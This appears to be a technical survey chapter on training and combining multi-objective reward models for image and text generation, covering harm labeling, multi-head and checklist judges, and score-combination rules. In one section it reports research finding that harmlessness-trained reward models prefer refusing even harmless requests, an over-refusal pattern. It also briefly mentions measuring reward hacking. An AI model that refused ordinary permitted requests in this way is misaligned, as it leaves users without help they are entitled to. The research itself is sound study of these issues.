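When Wu, Hu and colleagues had raters mark errors in answers, the raters rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore used whole sentences as the unit for factual errors and parts of sentences for irrelevance. For each question, marking the errors in one answer took about 6 minutes, the same time as comparing all six pairings of four answers. Marking therefore takes longer per answer but gives more information about each.

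A reward model trained to judge which of two answers was more complete agreed with the labels 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preferences. The two models were tested on different questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, raters also agreed with one another more on specific errors than on overall quality, which Wu, Hu and colleagues attribute to the more concrete definitions.

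GPT-4 Vision scored VisionPrefer's images from 1 to 5 on prompt following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, with a separate request for each. This produced 1.2 million preferences in about 15 days. On two existing datasets, the AI matched people's overall choices about 70% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other less often than that in ImageReward, and 78% of the time in the other dataset. An AI rater of that generation was therefore roughly as reliable as one more human rater. However, the comparison covered overall preference, so it provides little evidence of whether the AI judged harm or fidelity correctly.

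Wu, Huang and Wei also tested how much the harmlessness labels mattered. They retrained their reward model without them, used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and gave the resulting generator prompts likely to produce unsafe images. An automatic detector flagged 20.2% of its images, compared with 4.4% when the reward model had learned from all four kinds of label. Two other versions of the generator, each trained with a reward model built from people's overall choices, had 21.1% and 22.3% of their images flagged, so removing the harmlessness labels eliminated nearly all of the generator's advantage over these versions. Most images in VisionPrefer had the top harmlessness score, so a minority of low scores had this effect. Removing the labels for any other objective lowered the generator's win rate on that objective by only one or two percentage points.

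### Severity and disagreement over harm

In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) choose the label format based on how clearly a developer can define the unwanted content. For nudity, they ask people for a yes or no on each image and train the reward model to predict 1 or 0. For an artist's style, which has no clear boundary, they ask people to rank several images and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the rankings.

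A yes-or-no label doesn't show how severe a harm is, so PKU-SafeRLHF grades harmful answers at three levels. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without help. Moderate harm usually breaks a law and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time and needs a national or international response. A classifier trained on these labels found 85% of the answers with moderate harm but only 47% of those with minor harm.

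These levels describe what could happen if someone acted on an answer, but an image can harm people just by being seen, so images need their own scale. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of judgments about this kind of harm. They recruited 637 people, in 30 groups of similar size defined by gender, age band and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 images shown with their prompts. Raters answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on five-point scales or chose "unsure". They also chose the type of harm and could add a comment.

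Agreement between raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had deliberately picked images that earlier raters disagreed about, so ordinary images would produce more agreement. Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. When a woman and a man rated the same image, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score for harm to herself, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was 57% for a Black rater compared with a white rater, and 50.3% for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. These gaps were smaller when raters judged harm to others.

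These average differences are small, and most of the disagreement must lie between people within the same group, but the differences still change decisions about particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters drawn either from one ethnic group or from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the panel drawn from everyone else passed. A developer who hires five people from one background could miss those images, and the agreement figures would not reveal it.

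Trained safety raters and automatic classifiers missed many biased images when measured against the diverse raters. The majority of a panel trained in safety policy and two classifiers all passed 51% of the images, including 307 in the bias category. All three did better on sexual images, and the policy raters and one of the classifiers also did better on violent ones. Using an AI judge didn't help much either. A small model told to answer as a member of a given group had a correlation of only about 0.23 with that group's ratings, though a stronger model might do better.

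DIVE paid raters $22.50 for about 50 images, or 45 cents per judgment. At 32 usable judgments per image, each image costs about $14. Few developers will pay this for every image, but they can afford it for the disputed ones. Averaging the judgments would hide the minority's answers again, so the dataset should keep each rater's answer.

### How many outputs it takes to find harm

Harmful outputs are rare in ordinary samples. The Rich Human Feedback raters flagged and skipped inappropriate images, such as nudes, and this removed about 300 of 16,000 training images, or 1.9%. Suppose the rate is 1% and the developer wants 500 harmful examples:

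outputs to label = 500 / 0.01 = 50,000

If 1% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 50,000 would contain fewer than 500 harmful ones about half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching 500, the developer needs about 53,800 outputs. If one harmful output in ten is severe, those 500 would include only about 50 severe examples.

DIVE's raters took an average of 44 seconds per image. At that speed, with three raters for each image, the work looks like this:

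| Share of outputs that are harmful | Outputs to label for 500 harmful ones | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 18,500 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 1,850 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 93 |

The last row shows what targeted prompts can achieve. In the VisionPrefer tests, generators trained without harm labels produced flagged images about 20% of the time on unsafe prompts. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues wrote safety guidelines and example prompts for each category of harm, then had a language model generate new prompts at each level of severity. DIVE's images come from a public challenge in which people submitted prompts and images they considered unsafe.

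Targeted prompts also raise the base rate, the share of labeled outputs that are harmful, from 1% to 20%. If a classifier flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, then among 1,000 targeted outputs it flags 180 harmful and 40 harmless, so 82% of its flags are right. Among 10,000 ordinary outputs, it flags 90 harmful and 495 harmless, so only 15% are right. The developer also has to adjust predicted probabilities for the ordinary base rate. An output with a 50% chance of being harmful at the targeted rate has about a 4% chance at the ordinary one.

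That correction assumes that harmful outputs look alike in both settings. They may not, because a nude that someone tried to obtain can differ from one that appears when a user asks for a beach scene. A developer should therefore also label a random sample of outputs from ordinary prompts. If 1% of these outputs are harmful, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 harmful ones, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.4%. Using a classifier to select suspicious outputs for labeling takes less work, but the classifier will miss the same kinds of biased images that the automatic tools missed in DIVE.

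Harm labels also become outdated, since they describe the outputs of particular models. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, whose answers come from much older models. Developers who start from such a dataset should add labels for the current policy's outputs.

### A short label form

The form below is for one image. As in DIVE, raters see the prompt first and choose whether to view the image, so they can avoid some distressing material. The harm questions come early so that a rater can stop after them. Raters make a comparison only for the question about appeal.

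| Topic | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Do you want to see the image for this prompt? | Show or skip |
| Type of harm | Does it contain any of these? | Sexual, violent, hateful or stereotyped, dangerous, distressing, none, unsure |
| Degree of harm | How harmful is it to you? How harmful would others find it? | 1 to 5 for each, or unsure |
| Malformed parts | Click on anything malformed, unless the prompt asks for it. How well formed is the image? | Points on the image, then 1 to 5 |
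| Realism | If the prompt asks for a photograph, how much does this look like one? | 1 to 5, or doesn't apply |
| Prompt faithfulness | Select every word that the image leaves out or gets wrong. How well does it match overall? | Words in the prompt, then 1 to 5 |
| Appeal | Here is a second image for the same prompt. Which do you like more? | First, second, equal, or neither is good |

For a text answer, the rater would mark each sentence that the reference passages don't support, instead of answering the questions about malformed parts and realism. Each record should also include an anonymous rater number and the version of the instructions, so that researchers can check whether a later change in scores came from different raters or different instructions.

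## Training reward models that score several objectives

A developer who has separate labels for fidelity, prompt faithfulness and harm can train one reward model per objective or a single network with several outputs, called *heads*. A third option is a judge model that answers a checklist of yes/no questions about each generated sample. The choice affects how much computation each score takes, how many labels each objective needs, and what happens when the labels for two objectives conflict.

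### Losses for ratings, comparisons and yes/no answers

For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error, added up over the objectives:

loss = (predicted fidelity − rated fidelity)² + (predicted faithfulness − rated faithfulness)² + ...

Suppose raters gave one violin picture 6 for fidelity and another 4, while the model predicts 5 and 3. The squared error for the pair is 1 + 1 = 2, because both predictions are a point too low. The Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.13, because it depends only on the difference between the two predicted scores, and the model correctly puts the better picture two points higher. Squared error therefore teaches the model how high each picture's fidelity is, as well as which picture's is higher. Its drawback is that the model also fits the raters' habits. If a strict rater and a generous one give different scores to equally good pictures, the model can't match both.

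Cross-entropy is the appropriate loss for yes/no labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". For an output with score s, the loss is −log sigmoid(s) if the output is safe and −log(1 − sigmoid(s)) if it is unsafe. This loss gives the score a fixed zero point, which corresponds to a predicted 50% chance that the output is safe. That probability is accurate only for data with the same share of harmful outputs as the training set.

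Merged datasets rarely have every label for every example, so the standard practice is to leave the missing terms out of the summed loss. If a picture has ratings for fidelity and faithfulness but none for harm, it contributes two squared errors and has no effect on the harm head. Filling the gap with a zero would teach the model that every unlabeled picture is either as harmful or as harmless as the scale allows, depending on which way the scale runs. Terms can also be left out for questions that don't apply, such as whether the hands are well formed in a picture without people.

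In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) merged eight text datasets. They rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1, since one dataset used 0 to 4 and another 1 to 10. They also kept similar objectives separate. Two of the datasets had a "helpfulness" rating, but one set of ratings came from about 200 people in the United States and the other from GPT-4, under different guidelines. Where a label was missing, they skipped it. If all the harm labels come from provocative prompts, this leaves the harm head with no training on ordinary ones.

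| Design | Training labels | Loss | Cost per output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each objective | Any dataset for that objective | Whichever fits the labels | One run per objective | No help from other objectives' labels; unrelated score scales |
| Shared network with several heads | Merged datasets, with gaps | Squared error on the labels present, sometimes with Bradley-Terry | One run in total | Objectives can interfere; a weak head can distort the total |
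| Judge with a checklist | Yes/no answers, plus comparisons to set the weights | Cross-entropy for the answers, Bradley-Terry for the weights | Usually one run per question | Slow; the judge can answer wrongly; harm may get almost no weight |

### Separate scorers on a common base

Separate models are the safest choice when objectives conflict, because training on harm can't damage the fidelity scores. The developer can also replace the harm model alone when its labels go out of date. However, this approach requires keeping several large networks in memory.

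*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA-Reward, a system that scores pictures on several objectives using one copy of a base model. The base model is Phi-3.5-vision, which has 4.2 billion parameters and accepts text and images. For each objective, the researchers train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes the model's calculations while its original language weights stay fixed. They also train the layers that bring in the image and produce the score. Each objective still needs its own run of about 0.35 seconds, so scoring a picture on three objectives takes roughly a second.

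Zhou and colleagues derived 158,000 faithfulness pairs and 84,000 fidelity pairs from ImageReward's seven-point ratings and trained two adapters with the Bradley-Terry loss. They had no pairs for safety, so they used 8,100 images with yes/no labels and the cross-entropy loss. They tested the results on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs that differ on one objective. The figures below exclude pairs that a model scored as ties.

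| Reward model | Faithfulness | Fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 64.6% | 89.6% | 42.2% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 81.8% | 38.7% |
| LLaVA-Reward | 66.2% | 91.2% | 92.1% |

The two older models learned from overall choices, and on safety both picked the unsafe image more than half the time. LLaVA-Reward also has a larger and newer base than ImageReward, but a better base alone would probably have raised faithfulness by more than two points, so most of the gain on safety must come from the safety labels. The table does not show that the safety adapter's accuracy drops to 55.2% when ties count as errors, which means it gave about 40% of the safety pairs scores too close to separate. A policy would learn little from such ties.

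Image details tend to fade in the later layers of such models, so Zhou and colleagues feed the early image features directly into the scoring layer. This connection mattered especially for safety, where accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.1% without it. When they retrained the whole language network for fidelity instead of using an adapter, accuracy fell by nearly five points and training took more than twice as long.

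### A judge that answers a checklist

A score of 2.0 for fidelity doesn't explain what is wrong with a picture. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, therefore break quality down into about 60 yes/no questions. Annotators first placed each image on a scale for each feature, such as five levels of sharpness from "very clear" to "completely blurry". The researchers turned each scale into questions, including whether the image is clear and whether it avoids being blurry. With 3 million answers about 48,000 images, they trained a vision-language model to answer the questions itself. They built a similar version for video. The total score is a weighted sum:

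score = sum over the questions of weight × (1 for yes, 0 for no)

Xu and colleagues chose the weights by fitting this score to 44,000 human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Fitting so few weights takes little data. Accuracy on a standard test was 77.6% with 200 comparisons and leveled off at 81.3% with 4,000. Because many questions overlap, the fit can produce negative weights, which would imply, for example, that sharpness makes a picture worse. The researchers set those weights to zero and refit the rest.

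The weights for images show which answers count:

| Question, in shortened form | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 |
| Is it more than an empty scene? | 0.583 |
| Is the human body completely correct? | 0.082 |
| Are the hands perfect? | 0.072 |
| Is it free of serious harm? | 0.015 |
| Is it free of obvious harm? | 0.012 |
| Is it completely safe? | 0 |

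Suppose violin picture B, with the six-fingered hand, fails the questions about the body and the hands but otherwise matches A. It loses 0.154 points, so the model predicts that raters will choose A only 54% of the time. A seriously harmful picture that matches a harmless one in every other answer loses 0.027 points, and the prediction is 50.7%. This penalty is probably so small because few of the comparisons pair a harmful picture with a harmless one. A checklist shows how the model trades one quality against another, but fitting the weights to overall preferences still builds that trade-off into the score. A developer who cares about harm should use the harm answers separately or set their weights by hand.

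The judge can also misread images. On images held out from training, it correctly judged whether hands were perfect 90% of the time, but whether they were essentially correct only 26% of the time, much worse than guessing. The regression gave the second question no weight. VisionReward predicted people's overall choices between images about as well as ordinary reward models did, scoring 59.5% on its developers' own test against 57.6% for PickScore. Its advantage was much larger on six-second videos, where it scored 72.1% against 62.5% for the best alternative.

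Xu and colleagues also use the checklist to filter pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). They add up the weighted answers within each dimension, such as composition, fidelity or safety, and keep a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension. If the prompt asks for a bridge, a picture with beautiful light but no bridge can't win against a plainer one that has it, however high its total. The filter kept 760,000 of the 1.76 million possible pairs, which came from eight pictures for each of about 63,000 prompts.

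In a test on a video generator, with about 5,000 training pairs per run, ordinary DPO raised the overall VisionReward score from 4.30 to 4.52 but lowered faithfulness from 1.73 to 1.70. With the filter, the overall score reached 4.57 and faithfulness rose to 1.77. The amount of motion still fell, but less than without the filter. Since VisionReward both selected the pairs and scored the results, this test is weak evidence that people would notice the difference. The filter protects only dimensions with nonzero weight. In the video version, all four safety questions have a weight of zero, so every pair ties on safety and a harmful video can still be the winner.

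*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the checklist. The model is given 256 human comparisons and proposes rules that could explain them. A regression that penalizes long lists keeps the 20 most useful rules, and the language model then proposes new ones for pairs that the current list gets wrong. An existing vision-language model judges each image against each rule and outputs its probability of answering yes. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, the list picked the preferred image in 62.5% of pairs on an unfamiliar benchmark, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, a reward model trained on a large preference dataset. On the kind of data HPSv3 was trained on, HPSv3 was ahead, 74.0% to 63.9%.

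This requires fewer labels but more computation for each score. Twenty judge runs per image take about 21 times the computation of a typical vision-language reward model that gives one score. Kao and colleagues give the example of a training run with 10,000 prompts and four images per prompt, which needs 800,000 judge calls. They also warn that the weights reflect one preference dataset and may need refitting for other kinds of images.

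### Several heads on one network

A shared network runs once to produce all the scores. It converts the prompt and the output into a long list of numbers, called *features*. Each head multiplies the features by its own weights and adds up the results to get one score, so ten extra heads add almost no computation.

ArmoRM, the text reward model that Wang and colleagues built from their eight merged datasets, has 19 heads for qualities such as correctness, honesty, code style and safety. They started from an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted only the heads, using squared error. The fit therefore splits into 19 independent regressions that can run on a CPU. Training on one objective can't interfere with the others, but it also can't improve the features they share.

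A small network called a *gate* then combines the scores. It takes the features of the prompt, without the answer, and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two objectives, helpfulness and safety. An answer that complies with a request scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.9. For a math question, the gate might put 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, so the compliant answer wins by 0.76 to 0.42. For a question about making a weapon, the gate might reverse the weights, so the refusal wins by 0.78 to 0.34. Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten sets of comparisons and kept the rest of the model fixed.

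Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the answer, and weights that can't be negative can't cancel that effect. Before applying the gate, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They choose λ for each objective so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

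On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The largest gains were on deliberately difficult chat questions and on reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because ArmoRM was also trained on more data. Some of that data came from the same collection of math solutions as part of the reasoning test.

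The gate's weights depend only on the prompt, so an innocent request can get a low safety weight even if one of the answers contains something dangerous. The gate also learns from overall preferences, which brings back the mixed judgments that separate labels were meant to avoid. A developer can still combine the 19 scores with a different rule.

### Training ratings and comparisons together

Ratings are expensive, so heads that learn from them often have little data. Zhang and colleagues address this with SMORM, a text reward model that trains a rating head and a comparison head on the same network. Its loss is the sum of the two losses:

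loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + sum over the attributes of (predicted − rated)²

Here, s is the score from the comparison head, and the attributes are qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The two terms can use different examples. The network isn't frozen, so both kinds of label affect its features. After training, a developer can use the comparison head's score alone, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of these two scores.

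The main test used prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on one collection of answers, then ran best-of-n selection and proximal policy optimization (PPO) on prompts from another. They measured true quality with a separate, larger reward model trained on the second collection. A fall in that model's scores would suggest reward hacking.

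In one of the simpler systems they tested, Zhang and colleagues trained a comparison model and a rating model separately and averaged their scores. It worked well with PPO, where the reference score rose steadily, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than the comparison model alone. They attribute this to the weak rating model. For example, if the comparison model correctly scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0, but the rating model gives them 1.0 and 2.5, the averages are 1.5 and 1.75, and the worse answer is selected. An extra objective can therefore make the combined score less accurate if its own scores are unreliable.

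SMORM beat the other systems in both tests, and using its comparison head alone worked about as well as averaging both heads. The reference score came from a model, so these tests don't directly show that people would prefer the results. Joint training also improved the attribute scores, the weaker part of the model. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, about 20,000 rated answers and 40,000 comparisons, their average reached 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for a model trained on the ratings alone. The comparison head's score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 in a similar test with a smaller base model. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on unfamiliar prompts with the larger base model, even an ordinary reward model showed no clear sign of exploitation, though SMORM still did better.

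Their theory gives a condition for this benefit. They prove that if the attribute ratings, taken together, correlate positively with the comparisons, a high comparison score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. This assumption is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness, but doubtful for harmlessness when a user asks for something dangerous. The guarantee also covers only the average, so one attribute can score very low if the others score high enough to offset it.

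### When labels conflict

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied a case where that condition probably fails. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they trained reward models on the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness labels or both. They started from six small language models and repeated each run three times, for 54 reward models in all. Each reward model outputs a single score, so the models trained on both kinds of label had to fit both with that score.

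Specialized training produced extreme behavior. The first test below uses harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and the correct choice is the answer rather than the refusal. In the other two tests, the correct choice is the refusal.

| Training labels | Harmless but alarming questions | Questions to refuse, from the same test set | Dangerous requests |
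|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The harmlessness model seems to have learned to prefer almost any kind of refusal. The mixed model falls between the two. It scored 41.6% on dangerous requests, so it usually preferred the answer that complied.

Tanwar and Atanasova summarize the loss as retention, which is the share of test items the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialized model got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. These averages overstate the loss because the measure combines the successes of two models with opposite habits. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, retention would be only 0.5. The differences between tasks are more informative. Retention was above 0.9 on some simple tests of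 following instructions and about 0.25 on tests where a wrong answer is designed to look helpful.

The harmlessness models did best on several of those trick tests, scoring 74% on one where the helpfulness models scored 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading answers. A simpler explanation is that these models give higher rewards to whichever answer looks less helpful. That would also explain why they scored below 20% on ordinary instruction tests, where the helpful-looking answer is right.

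The researchers then identified the *neurons*, the individual units of the network, that were most active in each specialized model on its own kind of data. About half of the neurons in the two sets combined belonged to both, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons unique to either objective lowered accuracy by little more than one point.

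To test whether shared neurons carry information useful for both objectives or reflect a conflict between them, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these neurons from each specialized model into the mixed one. The results on harmlessness tasks are good evidence of a conflict, because the two copies usually moved accuracy in opposite directions, while copying random neurons more often moved it the same way. On helpfulness tasks the effect was close to zero, so the evidence of a conflict is much weaker.

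All of these networks are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect of mixing the labels may depend heavily on size. In one of the two model families, mixing lowered accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The other family showed no trend with size, but its largest model was the least consistent between runs.

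### When to share a network

SMORM combined labels that mostly agree and gave them separate heads on networks of 2 billion parameters or more. Tanwar and Atanasova combined contradictory labels into one score on smaller networks. Neither study varied label agreement, separate heads and network size one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Separate heads would remove part of the conflict, since an answer could then score high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. Some conflict might remain, because both heads would still depend on the same neurons.

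Joint training is most promising when two objectives depend on the same features and one of them has few labels. Fidelity and prompt faithfulness are good candidates, since both require the network to recognize the violin, the hands and the bridge. Harm is riskier to include, particularly for text, where complying with a harmful request raises one score but should lower the other. Giving harm its own adapter, as LLaVA-Reward does, keeps harm training from affecting the other scores. Training only a harm head on a frozen network does the same with less computation, but it works only if the network's features already distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones.

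A developer can test whether the objectives can share one model by training a specialized model for each objective and a shared model on the same base model and labels, then comparing their accuracy on each objective. If the shared model is worse at judging harm by more than the usual variation between runs, harm needs its own adapter. The harm test should include harmless requests that sound alarming as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise a model that prefers every refusal would look nearly perfect.

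## Combining the scores into one reward

The rule for combining the scores determines how much fidelity or safety the policy can trade for a more attractive picture. The developer has to make the scores comparable before choosing a rule.

### Putting the scores on comparable scales

Reward models score images on unrelated scales. In *SIFR* (2026), which trains image generators on several rewards at once, one generator averages 23.12 on PickScore, 12.03 on HPSv3, 1.08 on ImageReward and 0.313 on HPSv2.1. The same reward model can also use different units in different implementations. For example, the lowest PickScore in *ReCAST* (2026) is 0.77.

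The spread of the scores matters more than their average, because GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway. Suppose that preference scores for a prompt run from 18 to 26 and fidelity scores from 0 to 1. A developer who cares mostly about fidelity gives it a weight of 0.8 and gives preference 0.2. Going from the worst preference score to the best adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to the total, while doing the same for fidelity adds only 0.8, so preference has twice the influence with a quarter of the weight. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image training, where the rewards that vary most dominate a weighted sum and suppress the others.

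The usual remedy is to standardize each score over a batch of outputs by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch standard deviation, as GRPO does within a group. A preference score of 24 becomes +1 if the batch averages 22 with a standard deviation of 2. The weights then apply to scores with the same spread. But standardizing can exaggerate trivial differences. If nearly every picture in a batch is harmless and the standard deviation is only 0.01, two pictures that score 0.97 and 0.99 end up two units apart.

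Other methods rescale the scores to a fixed range. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, passes each chemical property through a sigmoid to map it to between 0 and 1. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) converts image scores into estimated win rates, using 16 pictures for each prompt. Win rates are easy to compare across objectives but, like preference labels, they don't measure how harmful a picture is in absolute terms.

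*PromptRL* (2026) avoids combining scores in different units by assigning each training prompt to one reward model and comparing pictures only by that model's score, so there are no coefficients to tune. But a picture made for a text-rendering prompt is scored only on text rendering, so the method is better suited to teaching capabilities than to reducing harm, which can appear on any prompt.

Equalizing the scales completely can also go too far. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge text answers against checklists of equally weighted criteria. For each criterion, they measured how much higher the judge's average score was for answers that truly met it than for answers that didn't. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this gap averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so some criteria counted for much more than others.

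They then used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap. The share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors. For example, one criterion might have a gap of 20 and a typical error of 3, while another has a gap of 2 and an error of 1. Dividing by the gaps turns these errors into 0.15 and 0.5, so the criterion that the judge distinguishes less clearly now adds more noise.

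Clipping worked better. For each group of answers, Fan and colleagues split the scores into a low and a high cluster, found the median of each, and moved any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. The share of correctly ordered groups rose to 77.2%. They also trained a small language model with GRPO, using a stronger judge and three random seeds per method. The model's score on a writing benchmark that runs from 10 to 100 rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with a sigmoid and 52.2 with clipping. A developer who standardizes scores should therefore also limit how far any single score can move the total.

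### Four pictures and four rules

Suppose the prompt is "a boxer after a hard fight" and the generator makes four pictures. Picture A is striking and well drawn, but the boxer is covered in blood. Picture B is decent in every respect. Picture C has perfect anatomy but looks dull, and picture D is attractive but has a mangled glove. All the scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The weighted sum uses weights of 0.6 for preference and 0.2 each for fidelity and harm.

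| Picture | Preference | Fidelity | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Minimum | Product | Preference, if harmlessness is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.2 | 0.16 | ruled out |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | **0.6** | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.5 | **0.43** | 0.5 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.23 | **0.8** |

Each rule picks a different picture from the same scores.

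A *weighted sum* lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. A's advantages over B in preference and fidelity add 0.18 to its score, while its extra harm subtracts only 0.15. This works well for qualities that people are happy to trade, such as lighting and sharpness, but badly for serious harm, and a higher weight doesn't fully solve the problem. If harmlessness had a weight of 0.25 and the other weights shrank in proportion, B and D would overtake A, but the same bloody picture would win again if its harmlessness score were 0.3. Fitting the weights to people's overall choices may make the problem worse. VisionReward fitted its weights this way, and freedom from serious harm got a weight of 0.015.

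The *minimum* sets a picture's reward to its lowest score. B ranks first, with a reward of 0.6. This method reflects the value judgment that no strength makes up for a weakness, which is appropriate when every objective is essential and 0.6 means about the same thing on each scale. But the policy gets no extra reward for improving any quality other than the worst one. If B's preference score rose from 0.7 to 0.9, its reward would still be 0.6. The minimum is also sensitive to error, since a single reward model that scores a picture too low can determine the whole reward.

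Under the *product*, percentage differences matter. C's preference score is 29% lower than B's, but its fidelity score is 50% higher, so C's total is 7% higher. A score near zero pulls the total close to zero, but high scores on other objectives can offset a moderately low one. The product is therefore a sensible compromise when all the objectives are necessary and partial success still has value. It requires scores with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every fidelity score would put B ahead, and the Bradley-Terry model allows this kind of shift. If scores can be negative, two bad scores can multiply into a good total.

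A *threshold* makes harmlessness a condition that each picture must meet. D wins because it has the highest preference score of the pictures that pass. Its mangled glove does not affect the result, but a second condition requiring fidelity of at least 0.5 would eliminate D and make B the winner. Thresholds suit harms with a clear limit, provided that the harm score measures an absolute level. The developer should apply the limit before standardizing, because a standardized score of 0 means only that the picture is average for its batch. Near the limit, small scoring errors can change whether a picture passes, and the rule needs a fallback for prompts where every picture fails. This limit applies to each picture, whereas the constraints in the next section apply to average harm and use an adjustable penalty.

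A stricter rule ranks pictures by harmlessness and uses preference only to break ties. This rule also selects D, because B, C and D tie at 0.95 for harmlessness. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so preference would rarely affect the ranking unless the developer first rounded the harmlessness scores to a few levels.

Some rules lie between these options. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places the sum and the minimum in one family:

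reward = (weighted sum of score^p)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula is the weighted sum. As p falls, the lowest score counts for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum. With equal weights, C has the highest reward at p = 1, but by p = −1 B's reward is higher than C's. A developer can therefore choose how heavily to penalize a low score instead of being limited to a sum or a minimum.

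A developer can also keep a sum and add a *veto*, which cancels credit when an output has a particular fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted scores for the criteria on a checklist, then sets the total to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed mistake from a list of pitfalls cancels the credit for everything the answer got right. A veto can give every answer in a GRPO group a score of zero, which leaves no training signal.

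### Giving less credit for scores that are already high

To make the product rule work with Bradley-Terry scores, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each output with a reference output for the same prompt. They call an output "good" on an objective if people would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that, and they add the logarithms:

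combined reward = sum over the objectives of log sigmoid(score − reference score)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgments on the different objectives are independent for a given output, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good on all of them. Subtracting the reference removes the arbitrary constant in each score.

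Suppose a balanced answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while a lopsided answer has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Adding the ordinary Bradley-Terry scores produces a tie, because the log-odds add up to 4.39 for each answer. With the transform, the probability that both judgments are good is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β = 1, the trained policy writes the balanced one 1.8 times as often.

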